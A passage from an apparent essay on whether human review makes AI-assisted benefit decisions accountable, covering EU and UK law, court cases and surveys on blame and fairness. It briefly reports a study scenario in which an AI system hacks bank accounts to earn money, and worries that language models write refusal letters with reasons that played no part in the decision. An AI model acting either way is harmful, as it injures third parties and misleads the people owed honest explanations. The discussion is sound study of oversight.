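### A reviewer who always agrees

Baum and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is pointless if he can make well-founded decisions only when he agrees with the system, because he never improves on its decisions. That may be true of the outcomes, but Amira also wants someone who can tell her why the decision was made. If two doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, each has made it. Similarly, Hale can agree with the agent every time and still be making the decisions himself, as long as he would have disagreed if the files had been different.

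That is hard to tell from the outside. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software, proposes as a test that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. Applying the test takes more than a day's files. Suppose two in every hundred refusals that reach Hale are wrong, and he reads 24 a day. On about 62 per cent of days he will see no wrong refusals, so agreeing with a whole day's refusals proves little. Over twenty working days he reads 480 files and should meet nine or ten wrong refusals. A careful official might miss a few of these, but if Hale agrees with all 480 refusals, it is hard to believe that he is judging the claims.

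Hale might also read every page and still be influenced by the agent's answer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees that a program has rated a defendant as high-risk and then notices mainly the facts that fit. To counter this, Hale could write down his own view before he sees the recommendation. His agreement would then be much better evidence that he had made up his own mind. But the department would lose most of the time it hoped to save, since he would have to assess each claim as if there were no agent.

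### Endorsing a refusal afterwards

The department might prefer to send the refusals at once and have Hale review only those that people contest. If 16 of the 60 claimants object, he can read their files in five hours and twenty minutes. Suppose Amira is one of them, and Hale reads her file three weeks after the refusal and agrees with the decision.

Babushkina points out in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* that until someone acts on a decision, the person making it can still tie herself to the outcome or distance herself from it. If Hale reviews the claim before the letter goes out, it is up to him whether Amira is refused. If he reviews it three weeks after the letter goes out, he can't make himself the person who refused her. Similarly, a woman whose brother sells her car while she is away didn't decide to sell it, even if she is delighted with the price and lets the sale stand.

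Hale can, however, decide whether the refusal should stand. If he meets the five conditions, this is a real decision, and it gives Amira much of what she wanted. She can question him, and the justification he gives will be his own reason for upholding the refusal. She can blame him if he skimmed the file, and forgive him if he admits it. But nobody can tell her what justified refusing her three weeks earlier, when no person had considered her claim.

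Reviewing a decision fairly is also harder after it has taken effect. To grant the claim now, Hale would have to admit that the department had made a mistake, which gives him a motive to find the refusal sound. The department could reduce this pressure by having him decide the claim afresh, without seeing the agent's answer, and by backdating any payment. But a later review can't give a prisoner back the months he has served, or help a patient who needed an operation in the spring. Reviewing only contested refusals also leaves out people who don't object, some of whom will be too ill to write.

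### Unread recommendations from colleagues

Human officials also adopt recommendations they haven't checked. The head of a benefits office might sign fifty assessments by junior staff without opening a file, and few people would say she had wronged the claimants. If that is acceptable, it can seem unfair to demand that Hale read the agent's recommendations, especially if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the junior staff.

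But if Hale signs a colleague's recommendation without reading it, the decision isn't his either. If his colleague Priya read the doctor's letter and recommended a refusal, the judgment was Priya's, and Amira could get the reasons from her, just as a minister can get them from an official. When the agent makes the recommendation, nobody has judged the claim unless Hale does.

Priya may have copied last year's assessment without reading the new letter. In that case nobody considered Amira's claim, and the department wronged her in the same way without using a machine. Walton accepts that institutions failed like this long before AI, but argues that AI makes the failure easier to commit and harder to notice. That seems right. Priya's carelessness would be a reason to check her work too, but Amira would still have just as much reason to complain if Hale signed the agent's refusal without reading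 it.

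## What legal rules and court cases require

Lawmakers have also had to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. In 1978 France passed a data-protection law that barred courts from using an automated profile of someone's personality in any ruling that assessed their behaviour. Public offices and companies could use such a profile for that kind of decision, but not as their only basis. A computer could still apply a fixed limit, because doing so doesn't assess anyone. The law thus made much the same distinction as the narrower version of the second-personal argument.

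### Article 22

The EU's present rule, which grew out of the French one, is Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. But an organisation may let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

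Lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, treats the article as a prohibition in principle and connects it with human dignity, because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. This idea seems close to Susienka and Tasioulas's view. But the exceptions are wide for a rule about dignity, which suggests legislators thought that people can give up a human decision and that other interests can outweigh it.

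If Amira lived in the EU, the department would probably rely on a law authorising its system. Article 22 requires such a law to contain "suitable measures" to protect her but doesn't list them. One of the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose but aren't binding by themselves, recommends the same safeguards in every case. Her claim also involves health data, which the department may use in an automated decision only with her explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. A disability benefit scheme could probably show such an interest.

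The person who intervenes need not have been involved in the refusal, and will usually arrive after it. Like Hale reviewing a contested claim three weeks late, he then can't give anyone's reasons for the original refusal.

### When a score is already the decision

Because of the word "solely", an obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to put a person at the end of the process. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, explain that lawyers had long recognised that this worked only if the person had the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. But on a widespread view, the article ceased to apply once somebody was in a position to check each case, even if that person followed the machine out of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

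The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained only in general terms and said the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it.

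So Hale's signature may not matter, even if he has the power to overrule the agent. If the department in practice refuses everyone who scores below 60, the law treats the score as the decision. The test is what the lender or department does with scores, and a reviewer's formal powers are only part of the evidence. A careful official who consistently agreed with the agent for his own reasons would not be depending on it, but the department might have trouble proving that.

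The Court also sent the woman to the organisation that could explain her score. If SCHUFA had won, she would have been left with a bank that didn't know how the score was produced and an agency that knew but had not officially made a decision. That would have been a smaller version of Kiener's problem of too many people to question.

### What the organisation must explain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires. Another court then asked the Court of Justice what such information consists of.

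According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the EU, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. The firm might, for example, tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could work out from it what had happened to them.

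The words "actually applied" could cause trouble for a department that lets a language model write its letters. If the letter gives Amira a reason that had no effect on her score, it does not describe the procedure actually applied, even if it is clear and polite. Given Chen and colleagues' findings, a department would be rash to send such letters without first checking them by rerunning some files.

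The customer still gets mostly a causal explanation. Dun & Bradstreet could report that a person with fewer changes of address would have passed, without defending the idea that moving house makes anyone a bad customer. The Court wanted the explanation to enable people to challenge the decision, so it is meant to lead to, rather than replace, an argument in which somebody has to justify the result.

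Firms often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a firm making this objection must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A judge could therefore learn more about the refusal than the customer does, though that is better than only the firm knowing.

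Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise text among the member states left out the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament also has a position. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies.

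### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats the matter mainly as product safety. To reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Amira benefits if an overseer catches an error in her file, but Article 14 doesn't entitle her to speak to that person.

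Article 14 is hard to apply to AI agents. Baum and colleagues point out that the usual models of human oversight are based on systems with identifiable moments when someone can step in, while an agent produces a stream of small actions. They think a supervisor who controls an agent through its agenda is arguably still exercising oversight in the article's sense. If regulators accept this, a department could comply fully by relying on an official like Hale in his new job, who can answer for the instructions but has judged hardly any of the claims.

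Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III covers areas such as employment, essential services and the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agent deployed by a public authority in 2026 could therefore run for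 four years before Article 14 applied to it.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives a right to people subject to decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may obtain from the organisation using the system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the European Parliament added the article late in the negotiations, and that it contains the only right in the act that, strictly speaking, belongs to affected people. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits, so the article covers Amira's situation almost exactly.

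It also reaches further than Article 22. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that it covers, in principle, any use of a system in the decision process that could substantially influence the outcome, even if a human made the final choice. Even if Hale read the whole file and refused Amira for good reasons of his own, she could still ask what the agent had contributed. The department also cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer. According to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, that classification depends on what the system is for, and human involvement is irrelevant to it under the Commission's draft guidelines. Some systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work are exempt, which could matter a great deal if a maker described an agent's assessments as "preparation" for Hale's.

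Whether Amira could use Article 86 today is uncertain. The act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions in the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed to December 2027. In addition, the exemption for existing systems, read literally, covers the whole act and not just the postponed part. The department could argue on either ground that it owes her no explanation yet. She could reply that the legislators listed what they were postponing and did not include Article 86. Both arguments are reasonable, and I would not advise a claimant to depend on hers.

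### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and Parliament used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to replace the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which appear in the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The new articles were not yet fully in force in January 2026, but have since replaced the old one, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

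Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now let machines make significant decisions using most personal data, but stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, including health data. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply even when the organisation relies on a law authorising the system, so on this point Amira's position would be clearer in Britain than in the EU.

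A person has to be involved in "the taking of" the decision. An official who looks at the file only after the letter has gone out may provide a safeguard, but he has not changed who or what took the decision.

The articles don't define "meaningful". They only require people to consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Secretary of State can make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A minister could in theory declare that 72 seconds is enough, which would settle Hale's legal position but give him no more idea of what was in the file.

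The safeguards in both the British and the EU rules stop applying once a human is sufficiently involved. This is sensible if that person has really judged the claim, because Amira then has a human decision-maker, and benefits law will normally give her an appeal as well. But it also gives a department a reason to describe a cursory review as a proper one. Article 86 avoids this problem because its right to an explanation still applies when a human makes the decision.

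None of these rules secures fitting blame or forgiveness. They differ on the other two demands:

| Rule | Someone to question | A justification |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A human who can reconsider, expressly guaranteed for contract and consent | Only if the challenge produces one |
| GDPR right to information, after Dun & Bradstreet | Nobody in particular | An account of how the system used her data |
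| AI Act Article 14 | Nobody; the overseer owes her no reply | None |
| AI Act Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The main elements of the decision, which may include its reasons |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A human who can reconsider, whatever the legal basis | Only if the challenge produces one |

### A letter that nobody decided to send

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen when judges hold that a decision requires a mind. In December 2014 the tax office wrote to Mr Pintarich, who owed it tax and interest, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest, by the end of January. He paid on time, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest. An official had produced the letter by typing some details into a system that filled in a template, and had not read it before it went out.

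Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter looked like the outward act, but the official had never concluded that Mr Pintarich need not pay the rest of the interest. There was no decision to waive that interest, so he could not hold the tax office to one.

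Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt as technology changed how offices make decisions, in some cases without any human mental input. He also worried that if an office could disown a letter by showing that nobody had thought about its contents, people who received an official letter could not be sure they could rely on it. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

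The majority's test seems to support the second-personal argument, because it makes the decider's mind essential, but its effect on Amira would be mixed. If no official had reached a conclusion about her, she could say that her claim was still undecided and ask the department to decide it. But an appeal usually requires a decision, so the department might tell her that she had nothing to challenge. A claimant whom the agent approved could be worse off, because the department might ask for the money back years later on the grounds that nobody had ever decided to pay him.

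Justice Kerr's approach protects both of them better, and it is compatible with the second-personal argument. A letter can bind an office even if no person formed the judgment it expresses, just as a contract can bind a company whose chief executive never read it. Treating the refusal as the department's decision gives Amira something to appeal against, but it doesn't imply that anyone at the department had reasons for refusing her.

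Legislators can produce the same result by statute. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Under such a rule, a court knows whose decision it is, but the department head may still be unable to explain it.

### Deciding in a minister's name

British officials made decisions in ministers' names long before they had computers. During the Second World War, the government requisitioned a food factory owned by a company called Carltona. The company objected that an official had dealt with the matter, while the Commissioners of Works, who held the power, had never considered it. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected the objection. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to handle personally, so responsible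 officials exercise the powers for them. In law the official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it, as he would for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

The principle has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions from the 1970s for trying to escape from detention. A junior minister had made the order detaining him without trial, but the Court held that the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider it personally. It relied on the legislation's wording and the seriousness of the power. So English law, too, sometimes requires a particular person's judgment when a great deal is at stake, although the requirement in this case concerned the minister's rank.

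Lord Greene's practical reason for letting officials decide on a minister's behalf applies even more strongly to 400 benefit decisions a day than to wartime requisitions. His constitutional reason also seems to extend to an AI agent, because a minister can answer to Parliament for choosing a bad machine. But in 1943 somebody at the ministry had considered whether to take the factory, and the law attributed that person's judgment to the Commissioners. When a machine decides, there may be no one's judgment to attribute. The principle also assumes that the official is responsible in his own right and that the minister can ask him for his reasons.

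Parliament has legislated on this point in Amira's field. Under the Social Security Act 1998, an official may make a decision on the Secretary of State's behalf, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Parliament may only have wanted to remove doubt, so the provision doesn't prove that *Carltona* fails to cover machines. Much like Hale in his new job, the responsible officer is in charge of the computer's operation, but the statute doesn't treat him as having considered anybody's case.

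American law has separated the decider's duty to consider the evidence from any duty to be questioned about the decision. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), which concerned the rates that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could take and sift the evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider it himself. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court disapproved of lawyers having questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision, since judges don't have to submit to such questioning and it thought he shouldn't either. The agencies were entitled to have the decider weigh the evidence and publish his findings, but not to question him about his reasoning. Susienka's argument, without Darwall's theory, requires roughly the same.

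### Signing what a machine drafted

Since 2025, judges and arbitrators have had to state their position on using AI. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, said he had used an AI tool to summarise the documents in a dispute about disclosure. He had checked the summaries and treated them as a first draft. He said that he alone had evaluated the arguments and that he took responsibility for the decision. Such a statement can't prove its own truth, but it is useful because it identifies which part of the work the machine did. The losing party can also test the judge's reasons on appeal.

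In October 2025, two American judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, told Senator Charles Grassley that people working for them had used AI in drafting rulings that contained serious errors. The judges had already withdrawn or replaced the rulings. That gave the parties a correction, but the judges addressed their explanation of the errors to Grassley.

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties agree to use. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025, at first for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues. Both sides have to opt in. They are usually businesses arguing about money and know what they are choosing, so their consent carries much more weight than that of a defendant who picks a machine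 because the local judges are prejudiced. Whether the award reflects the human arbitrator's own judgment depends on how much of the file he reads.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video game company Valve asked a federal court in California in April 2025 to set aside an arbitration award against him. He alleged that the arbitrator had handed his job over to AI, which the parties had not agreed to. He cited statements in the award that he said had no basis in the evidence, and ChatGPT output indicating that a machine had probably written part of it. The ChatGPT output is poor evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising machine-written text, but a losing party has few better options. Courts rarely let anyone question an arbitrator about his deliberations, for much the same reason that the Supreme Court protected the Secretary of Agriculture. That protection made sense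 when courts could assume that the decision-maker had deliberated, but an arbitrator who hands the decision to AI may not have.

### Remedies for a correct refusal, and an apology

Legal rights to a hearing and to reasons have one clear advantage over strict moral answerability, because they apply even when no one has made a mistake. The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case did not have to show that the credit score was wrong before asking how the firm had reached it, and Article 86 also covers correct decisions.

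Courts can also reject reasons that an official comes up with after the decision. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council turned down a homeless man's application for one reason and then defended the decision in court with another. The Court of Appeal rejected the new reason, holding that an official may clarify the reasons he gave at the time but should not normally replace them. The same objection might apply if a department sent out the agent's refusal and had Hale write a better justification once Amira sued. The usual remedy is to cancel the decision and make the department decide again, which could finally give Amira a person who judges her claim.

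The law mostly imposes liability instead of assigning blame. Someone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation, and the organisation is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for what caused the damage. Amira therefore doesn't have to find out who was careless, but she can also win without anyone establishing whose fault it was. Criminal law is meant to match blame to fault, but wrongly refusing a benefit is not normally a crime.

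No court can order Amira to forgive anyone, and a court-ordered apology would tell her little about the department's attitude. Legislators can, however, make apologies less risky. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty. The department's lawyers therefore have less reason to stop Hale from writing that the department is sorry. But the same rule lets the department apologise while denying that it did anything wrong, so Amira would have to work out from the rest of the letter whether it was accepting blame.

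## What experiments and surveys show about blame, fairness and apology

Laws such as Article 22 assume that people who face a machine's decision will want a human to reconsider it. Researchers have mostly tested such assumptions by describing a decision to members of the public and asking them to rate it. The results show how people react, which may not be how they ought to react. For example, most people might be satisfied with an explanation that had nothing to do with the decision. Their reactions still matter, because a department has to deal with how its claimants react, and Sparrow rests part of his case on public feeling.

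### Answers and blame in bail decisions

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked Americans about a Florida court that used an AI program in bail decisions. Each participant read eight short cases based on real defendants, four involving the program and four involving a human judge. In the first experiment, with 200 people, the program or the human advised the deciding judge, who always followed the advice. In the second, with 194 people, the program or the human made the decision. Participants rated their agreement, from −3 to 3, with statements about eight kinds of responsibility, such as that the program should justify its decision or that it deserved blame for violating the defendant's rights.

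Answerability got the highest ratings of the eight measures, for both humans and machines, while blame and liability got the lowest. The AI adviser scored 0.17 lower than the human adviser on answerability, but there was no significant difference when each decided alone. Participants also blamed humans and machines about equally. However, they thought humans had more authority, skill and obligation to do the job, and they gave human deciders much more praise.

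So these participants wanted a justification even where they saw little to blame, which fits Kiener's view that people can owe answers without being at fault. But someone who agrees that a program "should justify" its decision might think that the program owes the defendant a justification, or only that no court should use a program that can't produce one. Lima and colleagues take the result as support for research on explainable AI, which suits the second reading. They didn't ask whether a human supervisor should justify what the program decided, so the study doesn't test Hale's position. Their participants, recruited online, were also younger and much more liberal than Americans in general.

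### Where the blame goes

A defendant in these cases could blame only the program or the judge, but usually there is also somebody who set the machine to work. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty British and American participants blamed the AI more than the user, by 78 to 45 on a scale from 0 to 100.

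A second experiment, with just over 50 people for each version of the story, showed that this depended on who had chosen the crime. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. The ratings hardly changed when the AI had chosen the goal as well as the method.

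If people judge benefits decisions in the same way, they will see a refusal as Hale's doing to the extent that his instructions determined it, which is also roughly how far he can answer for it. But even a user who made an innocent request got 50 out of 100, which is still a substantial rating. Participants also judged the AI differently from a person. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human carried it out, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing.

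Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in two of four invented cases of accidental harm from generative AI, including a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it and the system itself. Thirty-six per cent gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

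The system's share of the blame had to go to somebody, and it often went to the victim or the user rather than the company. This happened in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers counted. The experiment is good evidence that blame moves in this way, but the range is too wide to show how often. The cases also gave jurors reasons to blame the victims. In the kidnapping story, a woman had posted videos that let the scammers clone her voice, and her husband paid without checking. Still, a small shift can be expensive for a victim, because some American states follow a rule called contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1 per cent at fault gets nothing.

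Amira could easily be in the victim's place. If people may not blame the agent for the refusal, some may decide she should have asked her doctor to choose his words more carefully.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) had predicted something similar in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, though by argument rather than experiment. Engineers build systems that explain themselves partly so that others can trace responsibility back to people. But on Scanlon's account, to blame someone is to respond to the reasons she acted on, so a system that gives reasons will seem like something one can blame. It will also seem more capable and deliberate than one that gives none, and people tend to blame agents more when they see them that way. Meanwhile, people will pay less attention to the developers.

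Their second worry is that an explanation may lead observers to blame the person who receives it. A letter telling Amira that she would have qualified with one more medical report makes the result seem to be under her control. If she then fails to get the report, or gets it and is still unsuccessful, observers may blame her, although she never had any control over the system. Lima and colleagues think developers could exploit both effects, and they call for strict regulation and for systems whose workings people can follow directly, without an explanation added afterwards.

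The later experiments support parts of this. Blame does reach victims, though Nguyen and colleagues shifted it by ruling out the machine, not by having it explain itself. The claim that a machine can shield its developers looks weaker. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their story, participants judged the developer to be an important cause and the user to be less of one, but they did not see the AI as less of a cause. People evidently don't treat responsibility as a fixed total unless someone makes them divide it up. None of these experiments compared a system that explained itself with one that didn't.

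Someone who delegates may also feel less responsible. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had an AI system report for them and could only set its goal on a dial from accuracy to profit. Of these people, 12 to 16 per cent were honest. The experiment didn't measure how responsible people felt, but a likely explanation is that turning a dial towards profit doesn't feel like lying. A director who tells an agent to close cases quickly is in much the same position, because she never has to tell anyone to ignore a doctor's letter.

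### Less outrage at a biased machine

If resentment responds to attitudes, as Strawson thought, people should be less angry about a machine's discrimination than about a person's. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) found that they were, in eight studies of hiring that favoured men. More than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States took part, according to a blog post, *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*.

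In experiments by Bigman and colleagues, participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm rather than the staff had reduced inequality. An early manuscript of the paper attributes the weaker outrage to perceived motive, since people were less inclined to think that an algorithm was prejudiced. Outrage rose again when participants learned that men at a company known for sexism had written the program. Strawson's account would predict this, because the discrimination could then express somebody's attitude.

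Participants were less likely to hold the company legally liable when the discrimination came from an algorithm, even though the company had chosen the algorithm and the rejected women had lost just as much.

The explanation based on motive is now in some doubt. In four studies with 1,252 people, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*) found instead that people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. This was a conference poster, and its summary doesn't cover outrage, so the main finding may still hold. Bigman worked on both projects, and it isn't obvious why their results differ. People may have changed their minds about algorithms after several years of news stories about biased ones, or the answer may depend on how researchers word the question.

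### Hearings and reasons

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether better procedure could make up for the lack of a human judge. Participants read about John Smith, who lost a dispute over a $2,500 camera, was refused bail, or got the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The judge or arbitrator was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't. The decision was either interpretable, meaning anyone could work out how much each factor had counted, or too complex to describe simply.

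The 1,710 people in the first experiment rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, which had 5,086 people and used only the bail case, the gap was 0.58. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.29 in both experiments, and interpretability raised them by about 0.30. Neither effect differed significantly between the algorithm and the human.

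Simply adding the two improvements gives about 0.59, which cancels the gap. A court that replaced judges who heard nobody with an algorithm that heard everyone and showed its working would therefore seem about as fair as before. But human judges who did the same would still seem fairer than the algorithm. Chen and colleagues base their case for what they call algorithmic offsetting on the comparison between the improved algorithm and judges who hear nobody. That is the right comparison for a benefits office whose officials have never had time to meet applicants.

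Surprisingly, the hearing helped even though John spoke to a computer that turned his words into text for the algorithm. The participants apparently thought the hearing was worth having, perhaps because it could change the result, though Van der Rijt and his colleagues might say that nobody was there to hear him.

Chen and colleagues also asked why people preferred the human. By their estimate, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap in the second experiment and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. The belief that a human would better understand John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and the belief that John would have more of a voice for only 2 per cent. If that is right, most people's objection to robot judges is more about accuracy and thoroughness than the second-personal concern, and it may fade as the machines improve. The researchers admit that the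 estimate depends on strong assumptions that the data can't test. The participants were also judging a stranger's case, which makes it easier to focus on accuracy than if they faced prison themselves.

Interpretability in these experiments didn't involve giving John a reason. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) directly tested the effect of giving reasons, with 4,250 people in Germany and cases much closer to Amira's. Participants read official letters rejecting an asylum seeker's request to move near his sister, a mother's application for a nursery place, and a student's application for a master's course. Some letters had an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated.

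The letters also differed in the explanation they gave. In the nursery case, some gave none, and some said only that the office had followed the applicable regulations, which tells the mother nothing about the reasons for the decision. Others set out the general rule. The most specific letters added either that the nurseries she had chosen were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered nurseries further away. The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of letter across all three cases, in points on a 7-point fairness scale, compared with a signed letter that gave no reasons.

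| Reasons in the letter | Signed by an official | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| What produced the result | +0.82 | +0.64 |

Specific reasons helped the automated letters more than the signed ones, reducing the gap between them from more than half a point to about a fifth of a point. An automated letter with specific reasons did clearly better than a signed letter with none. These results suggest that people dislike automated decisions partly because they expect to get no reasons.

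Less encouragingly, people rate a letter higher when it appears to justify a decision, whether or not it does. The empty sentence about regulations raised the rating of a signed letter as much as stating the actual rule did. The researchers had also written the specific reasons themselves, so participants could not tell whether those reasons had played any part in a decision. If a language model invented a plausible reason for refusing Amira, its letter would presumably gain the same half a point or more.

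The nursery letters offer a little support for Lima and colleagues' worry about explanations that shift responsibility. People thought it significantly less fair to tell the mother what she could have done differently than to tell her that the nurseries were full. They may have felt that the office was blaming her for wanting a nursery within walking distance. The other two cases showed no such difference.

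### A reviewer who barely looks

In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, only a signature indicated that a human had decided, and it added 0.58 of a point when no reasons were given. The department therefore benefited from printing Hale's name on letters he hadn't read.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, in which 7,651 people in two experiments rated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation made each decision. Participants rated the fully automated procedure less fair than the human one, as in 2022, but the mixed procedure closed the gap. ACLE (2025), a research centre in Amsterdam, summarised an earlier version of the study for a seminar. In that version, the human's review was either thorough or brief, and even a brief review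 closed the gap fully.

In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but saw little difference between human judges and humans working with AI. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), an earlier study of policing, school admissions and refugee placement, suggested that the amount of human involvement matters more than that result implies. Participants gave the highest ratings to decisions with a great deal of human involvement and the lowest to fully automated ones.

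Chen and Hermstrüwer's team warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad automated process look legitimate. Their result makes public opinion a poor guide to how much review is enough. In an opinion poll, a reviewer with 72 seconds a file might do as well as one who reads every page, and a department that cared only about looking fair would then have no reason to pay for the other sixteen officials.

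The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. In the earlier version, Black participants also saw a smaller gap between human and robot courts. This may be because people who expect less from human judges are less reassured when one glances at the file. That would fit Susienka's point that people whom human courts have treated with prejudice might reasonably choose a machine.

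These experiments don't show that Amira would be content with a brief review. The participants learned about the review before they rated the procedure, and they had nothing at stake. A claimant who took Hale's name to mean that he had read her file, then discovered that he hadn't, might be angrier than if the letter had said from the start that a machine had decided. Researchers could easily test this by telling participants the truth halfway through.

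### Anger and guilt, but little forgiveness

Fairness ratings are weak evidence about resentment or forgiveness. The best recent evidence on those comes from de Ruiter, who interviewed eleven users of AI companions twice each in 2025. Eight of them considered their relationship with the AI romantic.

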